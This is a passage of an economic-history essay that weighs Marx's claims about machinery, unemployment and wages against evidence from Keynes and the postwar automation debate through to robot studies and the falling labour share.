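Builders and machine-makers lose £50 million of income, so they spend £40 million less in the shops. The shopkeepers and their suppliers then spend £32 million less, and so on until total income has fallen by £250 million. If each worker produces as much as before, a quarter of the jobs disappear, although nobody has installed a new machine. Cutting wages need not bring the jobs back, because workers are also customers. If the government borrows £50 million and spends it on roads, the same process raises income and employment.

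Keynes showed how a fall in investment could leave a whole economy stuck with idle factories and unemployed workers. This filled a gap in the Marxist account of crises, since Engels had never shown why markets should lag behind production. Keynes agreed with Engels, in effect, that private owners sometimes fail to use what they own, but he thought the state could correct this by managing total spending, without owning the factories.

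The Second World War was a rough test of Corey's claim that the unemployed had become a permanent reserve. By Lebergott's figures, American unemployment fell from about 25 per cent in 1933 to little more than 1 per cent in 1944, within ten years of Corey's book. The armed forces had taken some 11 million people, but the number of civilians in work had also risen, from about 39 million to 54 million. Machines were more productive than in 1933, so they cannot have kept those people out of work.

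Reaching full employment took enormous government orders and a war in which few people objected to the cost. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki accepted that public spending could create full employment, but he warned in 1943 that employers would resist such a policy in peacetime because workers would no longer fear dismissal.

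## Full employment and the automation scare, 1945 to 1980

For almost thirty years after the Second World War, unemployment in the industrial countries stayed far below its level between the wars. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated these averages, with growth rates rounded here:

| | Unemployment, 1950–73 | Unemployment, 1974–83 | Yearly growth in output per hour, 1950–73 |
|---|---|---|---|
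| Britain | 2.8% | 7.0% | 3% |
| France | 2.0% | 5.7% | 5% |
| West Germany | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6% |
| Italy | 5.5% | 7.2% | 6% |
| Japan | 1.6% | 2.1% | 8% |
| United States | 4.6% | 7.4% | 3% |

Pay rose with productivity. In the United States, output per hour and the real hourly pay of ordinary workers both nearly doubled between 1948 and 1973. Over roughly the same years, real wages doubled in Britain and tripled in West Germany. Labour's share of national income held steady in the United States and rose in much of Western Europe until the mid-1970s.

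The figures for workers in these countries contradict the claims of both absolute and relative impoverishment. They also contradict the claim that the reserve of unemployed workers would grow, since unemployment was no higher in the booms of the 1950s and 1960s than in those before 1914. Rapid mechanisation did not go with high unemployment either, as Japan had both the fastest growth in output per hour and the lowest unemployment.

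Marx's claim that a reserve army persists is harder to judge. In 1965 West Germany had about 147,000 unemployed people and 649,000 vacancies, and it seems strained to call those 147,000 a reserve army. But German employers could also recruit from farms and from abroad. Farming's share of the workforce fell from about a quarter in 1950 to under a tenth in 1973, and by then some 2.6 million foreigners, many from Turkey, Yugoslavia and Italy, worked in the country. Marx would have recognised these recruits as his latent reserve. This defence works only if villages in Anatolia count as part of the German labour market, though Rosa Luxemburg had argued for counting them that way.

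### The automation scare

American unemployment looked more like what Marx had predicted, because each boom left more people out of work than the last. The rate was 2.9 per cent in the boom of 1953, 4.3 per cent in 1957 and about 5.5 per cent in 1960.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that blamed machines for unemployment. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and a car worker, James Boggs. They called the combination of computers with self-regulating machines "cybernation", and counted it as one of three revolutions, alongside those in weapons and human rights. The committee argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but that most people could buy goods only if they had a job. Displaced workers would live on small welfare payments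 and buy little, putting others out of work, much as Marx had argued about the dismissed carpet-makers in his example.

The committee estimated that over 8 million Americans wanted work but did not have it, twice the official count, which excluded the many who had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. It also proposed public works, cheap housing and licences to control the speed of automation. *Beyond Automation* (1964), published in the Marxist magazine Monthly Review, endorsed the analysis and added that capitalism could not resolve the paradox.

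Congress set up its own inquiry that August. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), reduced the problem to a sum. Unemployment stays level when

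growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours per worker.

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year, and another 0.4 percentage points would have stopped unemployment from rising. From 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year, helped by tax cuts in 1964, and unemployment fell to 4 per cent by early 1966 even though productivity was still rising. The commission therefore concluded that weak demand had caused the earlier unemployment. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," it wrote. It also found that productivity growth had sped up, from 2 per cent a year before 1945 to 3.2 per cent afterwards, but more than half of the acceleration disappears if one leaves out farming.

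The commission took displacement seriously. Farm output grew by only 1.4 per cent a year after the war while productivity grew by 5.7 per cent, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The commission wrote that many former farmworkers had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. It rejected the Ad Hoc Committee's diagnosis but accepted part of its remedy, recommending public jobs for the long-term unemployed and a minimum family income.

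Unemployment fell further, to 3.5 per cent in 1969. The war in Vietnam helped by raising government spending and taking young men out of the labour market, but employment went on growing after the war ended. It rose from 69 million in 1964 to 99 million in 1980, and the share of adults in work rose from about 56 to 59 per cent. The committee had been right that some people were leaving the labour force for good. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from 97 to 94 per cent. But far more women entered the labour force and found jobs. Unemployment in the booms of 1973 and 1979 was higher than in 1969, at 4.9 and 5.8 per cent. If automation had been the cause, productivity growth should have sped up, but it had slowed sharply by then.

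### Braverman on skill and control

Harry Braverman, an American socialist who had trained as a coppersmith, thought machinery mainly affected the nature of work rather than the number of jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers redesign work to take skill and control away from the people who do it.

Employers can save money by dividing skilled work into parts. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which only two need a craftsman's skill. A craftsman paid $5 an hour would cost $50. If the employer gives him only the two difficult hours and pays a labourer $2 an hour for the rest, the job costs $26. The employer must first find out how the craftsman works, and Braverman thought this was the purpose of the "scientific management" that the engineer Frederick Taylor had promoted from the 1880s. Managers studied each task, moved the planning into an office and gave workers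 exact instructions. Machines could take this further. With numerically controlled machine tools, a programmer put the instructions on punched tape, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched. Braverman thought clerical work was changing in the same way.

The growth of white-collar work seems to contradict him, but a typist does not necessarily need more skill than a machinist. Between 1947 and 1964, professional and technical workers rose from 6.6 to 12.2 per cent of American employment and all white-collar workers from 35 to 44 per cent, while manual workers fell from 41 to 36 per cent. Braverman complained that official statistics classed factory hands as "semi-skilled" because they tended machines, though many had learned the job in weeks. The National Commission had likewise warned that many manual jobs were highly skilled and many clerical ones were not.

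Studies of particular workplaces give Marx some support. James Bright of Harvard found in the 1950s that the skill a job required often rose in the early stages of mechanisation and then fell as machines took over the judgement too. The historian David Noble later showed that General Electric had an alternative to programmed tools, a system that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. Noble thought managers dropped it partly because it left control on the shop floor.

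Evidence on whole workforces goes against Braverman. In a 1986 British survey, 52 per cent of employees said the skill their jobs required had increased over the previous five years, and 9 per cent said it had decreased. People may flatter themselves in such answers, but they would probably have noticed a general loss of skill. Braverman accurately described what employers do when craft labour is expensive and the work can be broken into pieces. He was wrong to expect this to happen to most workers, because growing industries also created skilled jobs that had not developed from older crafts.

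### Kalecki and the end of full employment

In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), Kalecki gave several reasons why business would oppose public spending to create jobs, even though it raises profits as well as employment. If jobs depend on private investment, a government has to avoid shaking investors' confidence, but it loses this reason for caution once it can create jobs itself. Businessmen also feared that public investment would spread into their own industries, and they objected on moral grounds to subsidising people's consumption. Above all, full employment would remove the threat of the "sack", which Kalecki expected to lead to strikes and higher wages. He thought the higher wages would mostly push up prices, hurting people who lived on interest and doing little harm to profits, but he wrote that business leaders valued discipline in the factories more than profits.

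He therefore predicted a political business cycle. Governments would borrow and spend in a slump. In the boom that followed, big business and people living on interest would press them to cut their deficits, and the cuts would cause the next slump. He thought the United States had already been through this in 1937–38.

Full employment in Western Europe lasted much longer than Marx's argument suggests, but events after 1968 fit his argument better. France and Italy had huge strikes in 1968 and 1969. British inflation reached 24 per cent in 1975, and lenders lost money because inflation exceeded the interest they earned. From 1979 the American central bank and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation. Unemployment peaked at 10.8 per cent in the United States in 1982 and at about 12 per cent in Britain in 1984. Inflation fell to between 3 and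 5 per cent in both countries, and the unions were much weaker afterwards. Alan Budd, an economist who had advised the British Treasury, said in 1992 that he sometimes had a "nightmare" in which some of those in charge had wanted unemployment to weaken the working class.

That was only a suspicion, and there are other explanations. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled again by 1980, which would have caused inflation under any labour policy. Voters disliked inflation too. Not all British employers welcomed the government's remedy for inflation, and in 1980 the head of their main association threatened the government with a "bare-knuckle fight" over its economic policy. Sweden had some of the strongest unions in the world, yet its unemployment averaged only 2.3 per cent in 1974–83. There is strong evidence that governments accepted unemployment to restrain wages and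 prices, but much weaker evidence that employers pushed them into it to restore discipline.

Kalecki's mechanism also differs from Marx's. In *Capital*, the reserve of unemployed workers refills when owners invest less or buy machines, without any government decision. According to *Political Aspects of Full Employment in Retrospect* (Toporowski, 2023), Kalecki saw full employment as a transition to socialism.

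### How economists came to accept that unemployment restrains pay

By 1980 most economists agreed with Marx that unemployment holds wages down. In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that British money wages since 1861 had usually risen faster when unemployment was low. Ten years later Milton Friedman argued that if a government held unemployment below its "natural" rate, inflation would keep accelerating.

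Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz put Kalecki's point about the sack into a mainstream model in 1984. Employers in it cannot watch everyone, so they have to pay enough to make a job worth keeping. The lowest wage at which people will work properly is

wage = benefit + effort + (effort ÷ detection rate) × (job-loss rate ÷ unemployment rate + interest rate).

Here "benefit" is an unemployed person's income and "effort" is the sum that would just compensate a worker for working hard for a year. Suppose benefit is £5,000, effort is £2,000, a fifth of workers lose their jobs each year for reasons other than slacking, and the interest rate is 5 per cent.

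| Unemployment | Wage needed if employers catch a slacker once a year on average | Wage needed if they catch one twice a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £11,100 | £9,050 |
| 5% | £15,100 | £11,050 |
| 2% | £27,100 | £17,050 |

When unemployment is low, only a high wage makes dismissal a threat. In the first case, if a worker is worth £15,100 a year to employers, unemployment settles at 5 per cent. The unemployed would work for less, but employers turn them down because workers on lower pay would have no reason to work hard. Unemployment cannot reach zero, because the wage needed would then be infinite.

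This model supports the claim that a reserve of unemployed workers persists, without referring to machinery. Unemployment in the model doesn't tend to grow, because it stays the same if benefits, the disutility of effort and workers' output all rise together. Machines that set the pace of work, like those Braverman described, would reduce unemployment by making slackers easier to catch. If slackers were caught twice a year, unemployment would settle at about 2.5 per cent.

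In *The Wage Curve* (1994), David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald used surveys of millions of workers in a dozen countries to compare the pay of similar people in places with different unemployment rates. They found that pay was about 7 per cent lower where unemployment was twice as high. A later review of many such studies reduced this to about 5 per cent, after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. Either effect is far smaller than the one Marx claimed in 1847, when he wrote that 50 unemployed workers could set the wage for 1,000. If an area's unemployment doubled, its workers would lose only the equivalent of two or three years' pay growth at post-war rates.

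### Goodwin's cycle

In 1967, Richard Goodwin, an American economist at Cambridge, combined the effect of unemployment on wages with Marx's account of investment. He adapted equations that biologists use to model populations of fish and the sharks that eat them. Theocarakis (2021) sets out the derivation in *R.M. Goodwin "A Growth Cycle"*.

Let v be the share of the labour force in work and u the workers' share of output. Output per worker grows at a steady rate α and the labour force at a steady rate β. Each unit of yearly output needs σ units of capital. Workers spend all their wages and owners invest all their profits. Real wages grow at the rate ρv − γ, where γ and ρ are positive constants, so they rise faster when more people have jobs. Two equations follow:

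growth rate of u = ρv − (α + γ)

growth rate of v = (1 − u)/σ − (α + β)

The first equation holds because labour's share rises when wages grow faster than output per worker. In the second, (1 − u)/σ is profit divided by capital, which is also the growth rate of capital and output. Subtracting productivity growth gives the growth in jobs, and then subtracting labour force growth gives the change in the employment rate.

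In a boom, wages grow faster than productivity and labour's share rises. Profits and investment then fall until there are too few new jobs for the growing labour force. Unemployment rises, wages lag behind productivity, profits recover and the next boom begins.

Over a full cycle u and v return to where they started, so their average growth rates are zero. Setting the right-hand sides to zero therefore gives the averages:

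average v = (α + γ)/ρ

average u = 1 − (α + β)σ

If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, γ is 0.455 and ρ is 0.5, employment averages 95 per cent over every cycle, leaving an average of 5 per cent out of work. The model thus supports the persistent reserve claim but not the growing reserve claim, although Goodwin obtained the persistent reserve partly by assuming that wages rise faster near full employment. Labour's share also has a constant average, so wages grow as fast as productivity over the long run.

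Faster invention even reduces unemployment in the model. If productivity growth rises to 3 per cent, average employment rises to 97 per cent, because wages can grow faster before they cut into profits. (The gain would disappear if workers came to expect the faster raises and demanded more at every level of unemployment.)

*Testing a Goodwin model with general capital accumulation rate* (Grasselli and Maheshwari, 2018) tested a version of Goodwin's model in which owners invest only part of their profits and capital wears out. It used data for ten rich countries, mostly from 1960 to 2010. An earlier test had rejected the model, but a transcription error had made some of its published wage coefficients a hundred times too large. In the new test, predicted average employment differed from the actual average by only about half a per cent. This is weak evidence for the model, because a fitted line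 for wage growth always passes through the averages of the data, so the prediction will be close whenever wages have grown about as fast as productivity. The year-by-year paths looked nothing like Goodwin's regular cycles, and the model could not reproduce the downward trend in labour's share.

The two researchers found that real wages grew faster when employment was higher in all ten countries, though the effect was not statistically significant in Canada. Excluding Italy, where the estimate was unreliable, one extra percentage point of employment was associated with 0.11 to 0.75 percentage points more wage growth a year.

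### Can inventions lower both wages and profits?

Goodwin's model leaves out one of Marx's main mechanisms, because its rate of technical change stays the same whatever the level of wages. Marx thought high wages led owners to buy machines, and he expected the machines eventually to lower the rate of profit, because in his theory only labour produces surplus value.

The economist Paul Samuelson stated in 1957, as *The transformation from value determination to value realization* recounts, that if owners adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, and the real wage stays the same, competition cannot leave the general rate of profit lower than before. This conflicts with Marx's claim that mechanization tends to lower the rate of profit. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved Samuelson's result for an economy with many industries.

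An economy that grows only corn shows why. The old method uses 40 bushels of seed and ten workers to grow 100 bushels. The new one uses 60 bushels of seed and four workers.

| | Wage per worker | Seed | Total wages | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| New method, same wage | 4 | 60 | 16 | 24 | 32% |
| New method, higher wage | 5 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
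| New method, same labour share | 6⅔ | 60 | 26⅔ | 13⅓ | 15% |

The ratio of seed to wages rises from 1 to almost 4 in the second row, but the rate of profit still goes up. That rate falls below 25 per cent only if the wage rises above 5 bushels. So inventions can lower the wage or the rate of profit, but not both.

In *Technical change and the profit rate*, Bowles (1981) gave a short proof for many industries. It compares the new method with an imaginary version that needs more of one input, just enough to cost as much as the old method. In the example, that would be 64 bushels of seed. Since the imaginary version costs the same as the old method, every price and the rate of profit can stay as they were. The real new method needs less of that input, so the rate of profit must be higher. The proof assumes that there is no scarce land, each industry makes one product, all labour is alike, production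 uses up all capital within the period, and owners judge new methods at long-run competitive prices. Bowles added that the theorem does not disprove a falling rate of profit, because real wages may rise.

In *Marx after Okishio*, Basu and Orellana (2022) examine that case and show that the rate of profit can fall if workers win wages high enough to keep the rate of exploitation constant, as Marx often assumed. In the last row of the table, for example, workers keep two-thirds of the crop left after replacing the seed, and the rate of profit drops to 15 per cent. Owners could not have avoided this by keeping the old method, which would lose money at the new wage. Okishio himself wrote in 2000 that the assumption of a constant real wage could not be maintained. Without that assumption the rate of profit can fall as Marx predicted, but in this example it does so only if each employed worker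 is paid two-thirds more corn than before.

Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, argues that when owners buy a machine that lasts for years, they count wear as a cost but not the profit they could have earned on the money tied up in it. Suppose a £1,000 machine lasts ten years and saves £150 a year in wages. After £100 for wear, costs fall by £50 a year, so on this rule the owner buys it. But £50 is a return of only 5 per cent, and if the general rate is 20 per cent, machines like this will pull it down. An owner who considered what else £1,000 could earn would not buy the machine. Lyu's result therefore depends on owners ignoring those alternatives, which they might do in a price war but hardly as a rule. American data for 1947–2018 also favour Okishio. Li, Gu and Liang found that a rising composition of capital went with a higher rate of profit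 once they allowed for changes in the real wage.

The theorem bears on Marx's predictions mainly through wages. In a 1962 passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Samuelson called the reserve army the "real Achilles' heel" of Marx's account of wages. He argued that under perfect competition, inventions will raise real wages unless they save so much labour that the rate of profit rises immensely. That exception resembles what Robert Allen thinks happened in Britain before 1840, when profits rose and wages barely moved.

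The theorem does not show what happens to employment. In the corn economy, the new method needs four workers where the old one needed ten. The other six will find work growing corn only if the harvest becomes two and a half times as large.

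## Computers, robots and the world labour force, 1980 to 2022

After 1980, computers spread through offices and robots spread through car plants. Many economists now use a model that starts from tasks instead of whole jobs to study how such machines affect employment.

### The task model

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) treat production as a list of tasks, such as welding, painting and inspection. Some tasks require people, while either people or robots can do the others, and owners choose whichever is cheaper. For example, people might do 80 of the 100 tasks in a car plant until robots take over eight of those 80.

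1. Robots displace workers. The plant now needs a tenth fewer people to make the same number of cars, because they do 72 tasks instead of 80.
2. Lower costs raise demand. Cars become cheaper, so the plant sells more and hires people for the remaining 72 tasks. It gets back to its old workforce if sales rise by 11 per cent. Car buyers may also have money left over for goods that other people make.
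3. New tasks appear. Somebody has to program the robots and design the new models they make possible. If the plant adds enough tasks that people do better than machines, people can end up with as large a share of the work as before.

The second step helps more when the robots save more money. If the work costs $20 an hour with a person and $19 with a robot, the owner will buy the robot, but the price of a car will hardly change. If the robot costs $5, the same people lose their tasks, but cars become much cheaper. In this model, the worst machine for workers is one that is barely worth buying. Ricardo's capitalist bought such a machine, and made the same £2,000 with it as without it.

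The model keeps about half of Marx's argument.

| Marx's step | In the task model |
|---|---|
| Owners buy a machine when it costs less than the wages it saves | Kept |
| The machine displaces workers and cuts labour's share of income in that industry | Kept |
| Nothing guarantees that the savings will re-employ as many people | Kept, but large savings make it likelier |
| Only labour creates surplus value | Dropped, since a robot can stand in for a worker |
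| The share of spending that goes to wages keeps falling | Dropped, since new tasks can raise it again |
| A reserve of unemployed workers holds wages down | Dropped, since wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one |

The last row matters most for Marx's predictions. Robots can reduce employment in the model, but only because wages fall and some people then choose to work less, so everyone who looks for a job finds one. Marx assumed that some workers cannot find jobs. According to Cámara Izquierdo, a basic postulate of Marx's law is that the supply of workers never limits accumulation, because owners can always draw on this reserve. The task model is therefore useful for measuring displacement but poorly suited to testing whether a reserve army exists.

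### Why an industry's jobs grow and then shrink

American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Rising productivity alone cannot explain the fall, because productivity had been rising since the power loom arrived in 1814, and the industry had added workers for most of that time. Bessen (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If the mills supplied all of that cloth, they needed more than three times as many workers.

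Bessen's explanation is that buyers stopped responding to lower prices. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If competition passes the whole gain in productivity on to buyers, then for small changes

percentage change in jobs = percentage change in output per worker × (elasticity − 1).

A 1 per cent gain in output per worker raises employment by 1 per cent if the elasticity is 2, but cuts it by half a per cent if the elasticity is 0.5.

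When cloth was expensive, many people owned only one set of clothes. Lower prices let them buy a second set, and later curtains. Once most households had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts raised sales only slightly, and each improvement in production reduced employment. American steel followed the same pattern, with production workers falling from over 500,000 in 1958 to 100,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of these job losses, particularly after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

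This helps explain why Marx was wrong about cotton. He thought the job losses of 1861–68 were permanent, but at that time cheaper cloth could still attract many new buyers. Machines did eventually replace the mill workers, though long after he expected.

The argument covers one industry at a time. Total employment holds up only if other industries are growing when the old ones shrink. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, expects workers to face difficult moves between industries rather than mass unemployment. That is a reasonable reading of the past two centuries, but the argument doesn't guarantee that new industries will grow soon enough to replace the lost jobs.

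### Robots in the United States, Germany and elsewhere

Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to study American robots between 1990 and 2007. They had no local counts of robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from how many robots each of 19 industries had installed and how many local people had worked in each industry beforehand. An area with many car plants counts as highly exposed, because car makers own 38 per cent of all robots. American firms might also buy robots because their industry is already in trouble, so they relied on the pattern of robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

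The country added about one robot per thousand workers over the period. In an area with that average exposure, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to an area with no exposure. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including some in shops and building firms whose customers had less to spend. The exposed areas had not been doing worse than others before 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses from computers or other equipment.

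"Robots and Jobs" estimates that, across the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. One robot per thousand workers was roughly 120,000 robots, so the national loss comes to about 400,000 jobs. American employment rose from 119 million to 146 million between 1990 and 2007. Robots may have done real damage in some towns with little effect on total employment.

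Other countries' experience was better. Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 in *Robots at Work*. They ranked industries by the share of 1980 working hours spent on jobs that robots later became able to do, according to their LSE article on an earlier version of the paper. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

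Germany is the most useful comparison, because it had far more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the American method to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014, when the average area gained between four and five robots per thousand workers. Each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs but added about two service jobs, mostly in firms that sell services such as computing, cleaning and security to other businesses. Total employment did not change. The margins of error are wide, however, and the estimated gain in services is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the true gain could be zero.

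Dauth and colleagues used social security records to follow individual workers. People already in the exposed plants were more likely to stay with their employer, which often moved them to better-paid work. Those who had to leave lost a good deal of income. Young people bore most of the displacement, though without being dismissed. The factories hired fewer of them, so they started in services instead, and more of them went to university. Job losses were concentrated where unions were weak, which suggests that workers' bargaining position affects who bears the losses when machines are introduced, as Marx thought.

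### How local losses fit with stable national employment

Studies that compare places can overstate or understate national job losses. Suppose two towns have 1,000 jobs each, and only one makes cars. Robots eliminate 60 jobs in the car town's factory and shops, but cheaper cars leave households in both towns with more to spend, which creates 30 jobs in each. The car town ends up with 60 fewer jobs than the other town, although total employment has not changed.

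| | Before | Lost to robots | Gained from cheaper cars | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car town | 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 970 |
| Other town | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 1,030 |
| Both | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 2,000 |

A researcher who compares the towns finds that the car town lost 60 jobs to robots relative to its neighbour. That is correct, but total employment is unchanged because each town also gained 30 jobs, which the comparison cannot detect. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to estimate gains of this kind from their model of trade between areas, which reduced their estimate from six jobs lost per robot locally to 3.3 nationally. The local figure comes fairly directly from the data, but the national one depends on the model and could be too high or too low.

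American unemployment did not rise from one boom to the next after 1980, which counts against the claim that the reserve of unemployed workers keeps growing. The rate averaged 5.3 per cent in 1989, 4.0 in 2000, 4.6 in 2007 and 3.6 in 2022. But it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from 94 per cent in 1980 to 89 per cent in 2022, continuing a decline that began in the 1950s, while the share of women that age rose from 64 to 76 per cent. New hospital jobs for women keep the national figure steady but do not help men whose factories have closed.

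### The telephone operators

Robots have not been in use long enough to show the effects of automation over a generation, but dial telephones have. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. The telephone company AT&T then replaced most local operators with mechanical switches, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced the results in 2,846 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940.

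When a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent. The lost jobs made up about 2 per cent of employment for that age group. Women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came of age earlier. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others served food for lower pay. The limited wage records do not show a general fall in young women's pay.

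The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to track women between censuses even when their surnames changed. Operators over 25 whose city switched to dial were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the next census than similar women elsewhere. Those still working were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. A government survey from the time is consistent with these findings. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 had other jobs with the telephone company a year later, 33 worked in other industries, and the other 27 had neither kind of job.

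The operators' losses support Marx's main objection to compensation theory, but the young women's jobs count against any claim that the work was gone for good. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had predicted. The recovery was weaker in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Depression had cut demand, which suggests that new tasks depend on customers as well as available workers.

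### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured new kinds of work across the American economy. They compared the job titles that the Census Bureau listed from 1940 to 2018 and used patents to identify inventions that automate an occupation's tasks or make its output more valuable. They found that about 60 per cent of people employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Marx had found only about 1 per cent of workers in entirely new industries in 1861, but his count would have missed new occupations in old industries, such as a computer programmer in a bank.

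Although 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had new job titles, the number with old titles had also grown since 1940. The United States had about 45 million people in work in 1940 and about 156 million in 2018, so roughly 62 million still had titles from the old list, more than the whole workforce of 1940. Some of the new titles are only finer divisions of an older trade. Still, the 60 per cent figure shows that a list of the jobs machines can do today is a poor guide to employment in eighty years.

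Before 1980, much of the new work was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. According to *New Frontiers*, inventions that automate tasks have reduced the demand for labour more strongly in the past four decades than before, while inventions that help workers have not become more powerful.

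Historians and economists disagree about how digital technology has affected workers. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, describe the digital technologies since about 1970 as mostly assisting workers, not replacing them. The patent evidence suggests a mixture of the two that is less favourable to workers. Schneider and Vipond add that the economy as a whole has created more jobs than it has lost over the past two hundred years, though some workers were unemployed for a time or saw their skills lose value.

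### The fall in the labour share

After the mid-1970s, labour's share of income fell in many rich countries. In 2014 the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported declines in 42 of the 59 countries with long enough records, including the United States, China, Japan and Germany. The table combines American and German official figures, Chinese figures that Chong-En Bai and Zhenjie Qian published in 2010, and estimates by the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Their definitions differ, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

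| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| United States, business sector | 64% (early 1980s) | 58% (2012) |
| Germany | 72% (2000) | 64% (2007), about 70% (2019) |
| China | 59% (1995) | 47% (2007) |
| Median OECD country | 66% (1990) | 62% (2009) |
| World | 53.9% (2004) | 52.3% (2024) |

The ILO later revised the recent world figures slightly, to 53.0 per cent in 2014 and 52.4 per cent in 2024. The fall is small in percentage points, but the ILO calculated that workers would have received $2.4 trillion more in 2024 if their share of income had stayed at its 2004 level.

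Part of the decline in the labour share comes from how statisticians measure it. In 2004, China's statisticians changed how they divided the income of the self-employed between labour and capital, which immediately lowered the measured labour share. In the United States, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin traced about a third of the headline fall to a similar assumption about self-employed income.

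Software also makes the labour share harder to measure. Suppose a firm adds £100 of value and pays £65 in wages, including £10 to its own programmers. Its labour share is 65 per cent. If statisticians start to count the program they write as a £10 investment, the firm's output becomes £110 and its profit £45. The labour share drops to 59 per cent, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh and two colleagues argued in 2020 that changes of this kind explain the whole decline in the American labour share. This may overstate the effect, since owners do receive the income the software later earns.

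Housing also affects the figures, because rents count as capital income, including the rent that homeowners are treated as paying themselves. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton excluded housing and self-employment and found that the labour share fell clearly in the United States but was roughly stable in Europe.

Economists have explained the real part of the fall in labour's share of income in several ways. The task model predicts a lower labour share in any industry that automates, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern in industries that adopted robots. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper machines, especially computers. Elsby and his colleagues put more weight on American firms moving labour-intensive work abroad. David Autor and others found that sales had shifted towards very large firms that spend a small share of their income on wages,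 which resembles Marx's centralisation of capital. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers blamed the decline of unions.

These causes are hard to separate because they occurred together, but technology is unlikely to be the only one. British and German firms could buy the same machines, yet Britain's share changed little while Germany's fell sharply and then mostly recovered. The American record after 1980 supports Marx's prediction of relative impoverishment, but the European record gives it much less support. Neither shows a steady fall in the share since his time.

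### A reserve army outside the rich countries

Many Marxists think that national figures from rich countries miss most of the reserve army of labour. In 1954 the economist Arthur Lewis described poor countries in which factories could hire from the villages for a long time without raising wages. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* notes that Lewis saw himself as working in the tradition of Marx and Adam Smith. Lewis expected wages to rise once the villages ran out of spare labour, whereas Marx's general law implies that capital will keep finding or creating more.

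John Bellamy Foster, Robert McChesney and R. Jamil Jonna applied Marx's idea of a reserve army of labour to the whole world in *Monthly Review* in 2011. They counted up to 2.4 billion people in this reserve army, compared with 1.4 billion in wage work. This included the unemployed, people who worked for themselves or their families without security, and everyone aged 25 to 54 outside the labour force. They argued that multinational companies use the reserve army by moving production to low-wage countries, and that the threat of moving also holds down pay in rich ones.

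The total depends heavily on the definition, which here includes prosperous shopkeepers and parents who prefer to stay at home. But an unemployment rate would be even more misleading. A woman in Dhaka with no savings or unemployment benefit cannot afford to spend months looking for a job, so she sells vegetables and counts as employed. Marx would have put her in the stagnant part of the reserve army.

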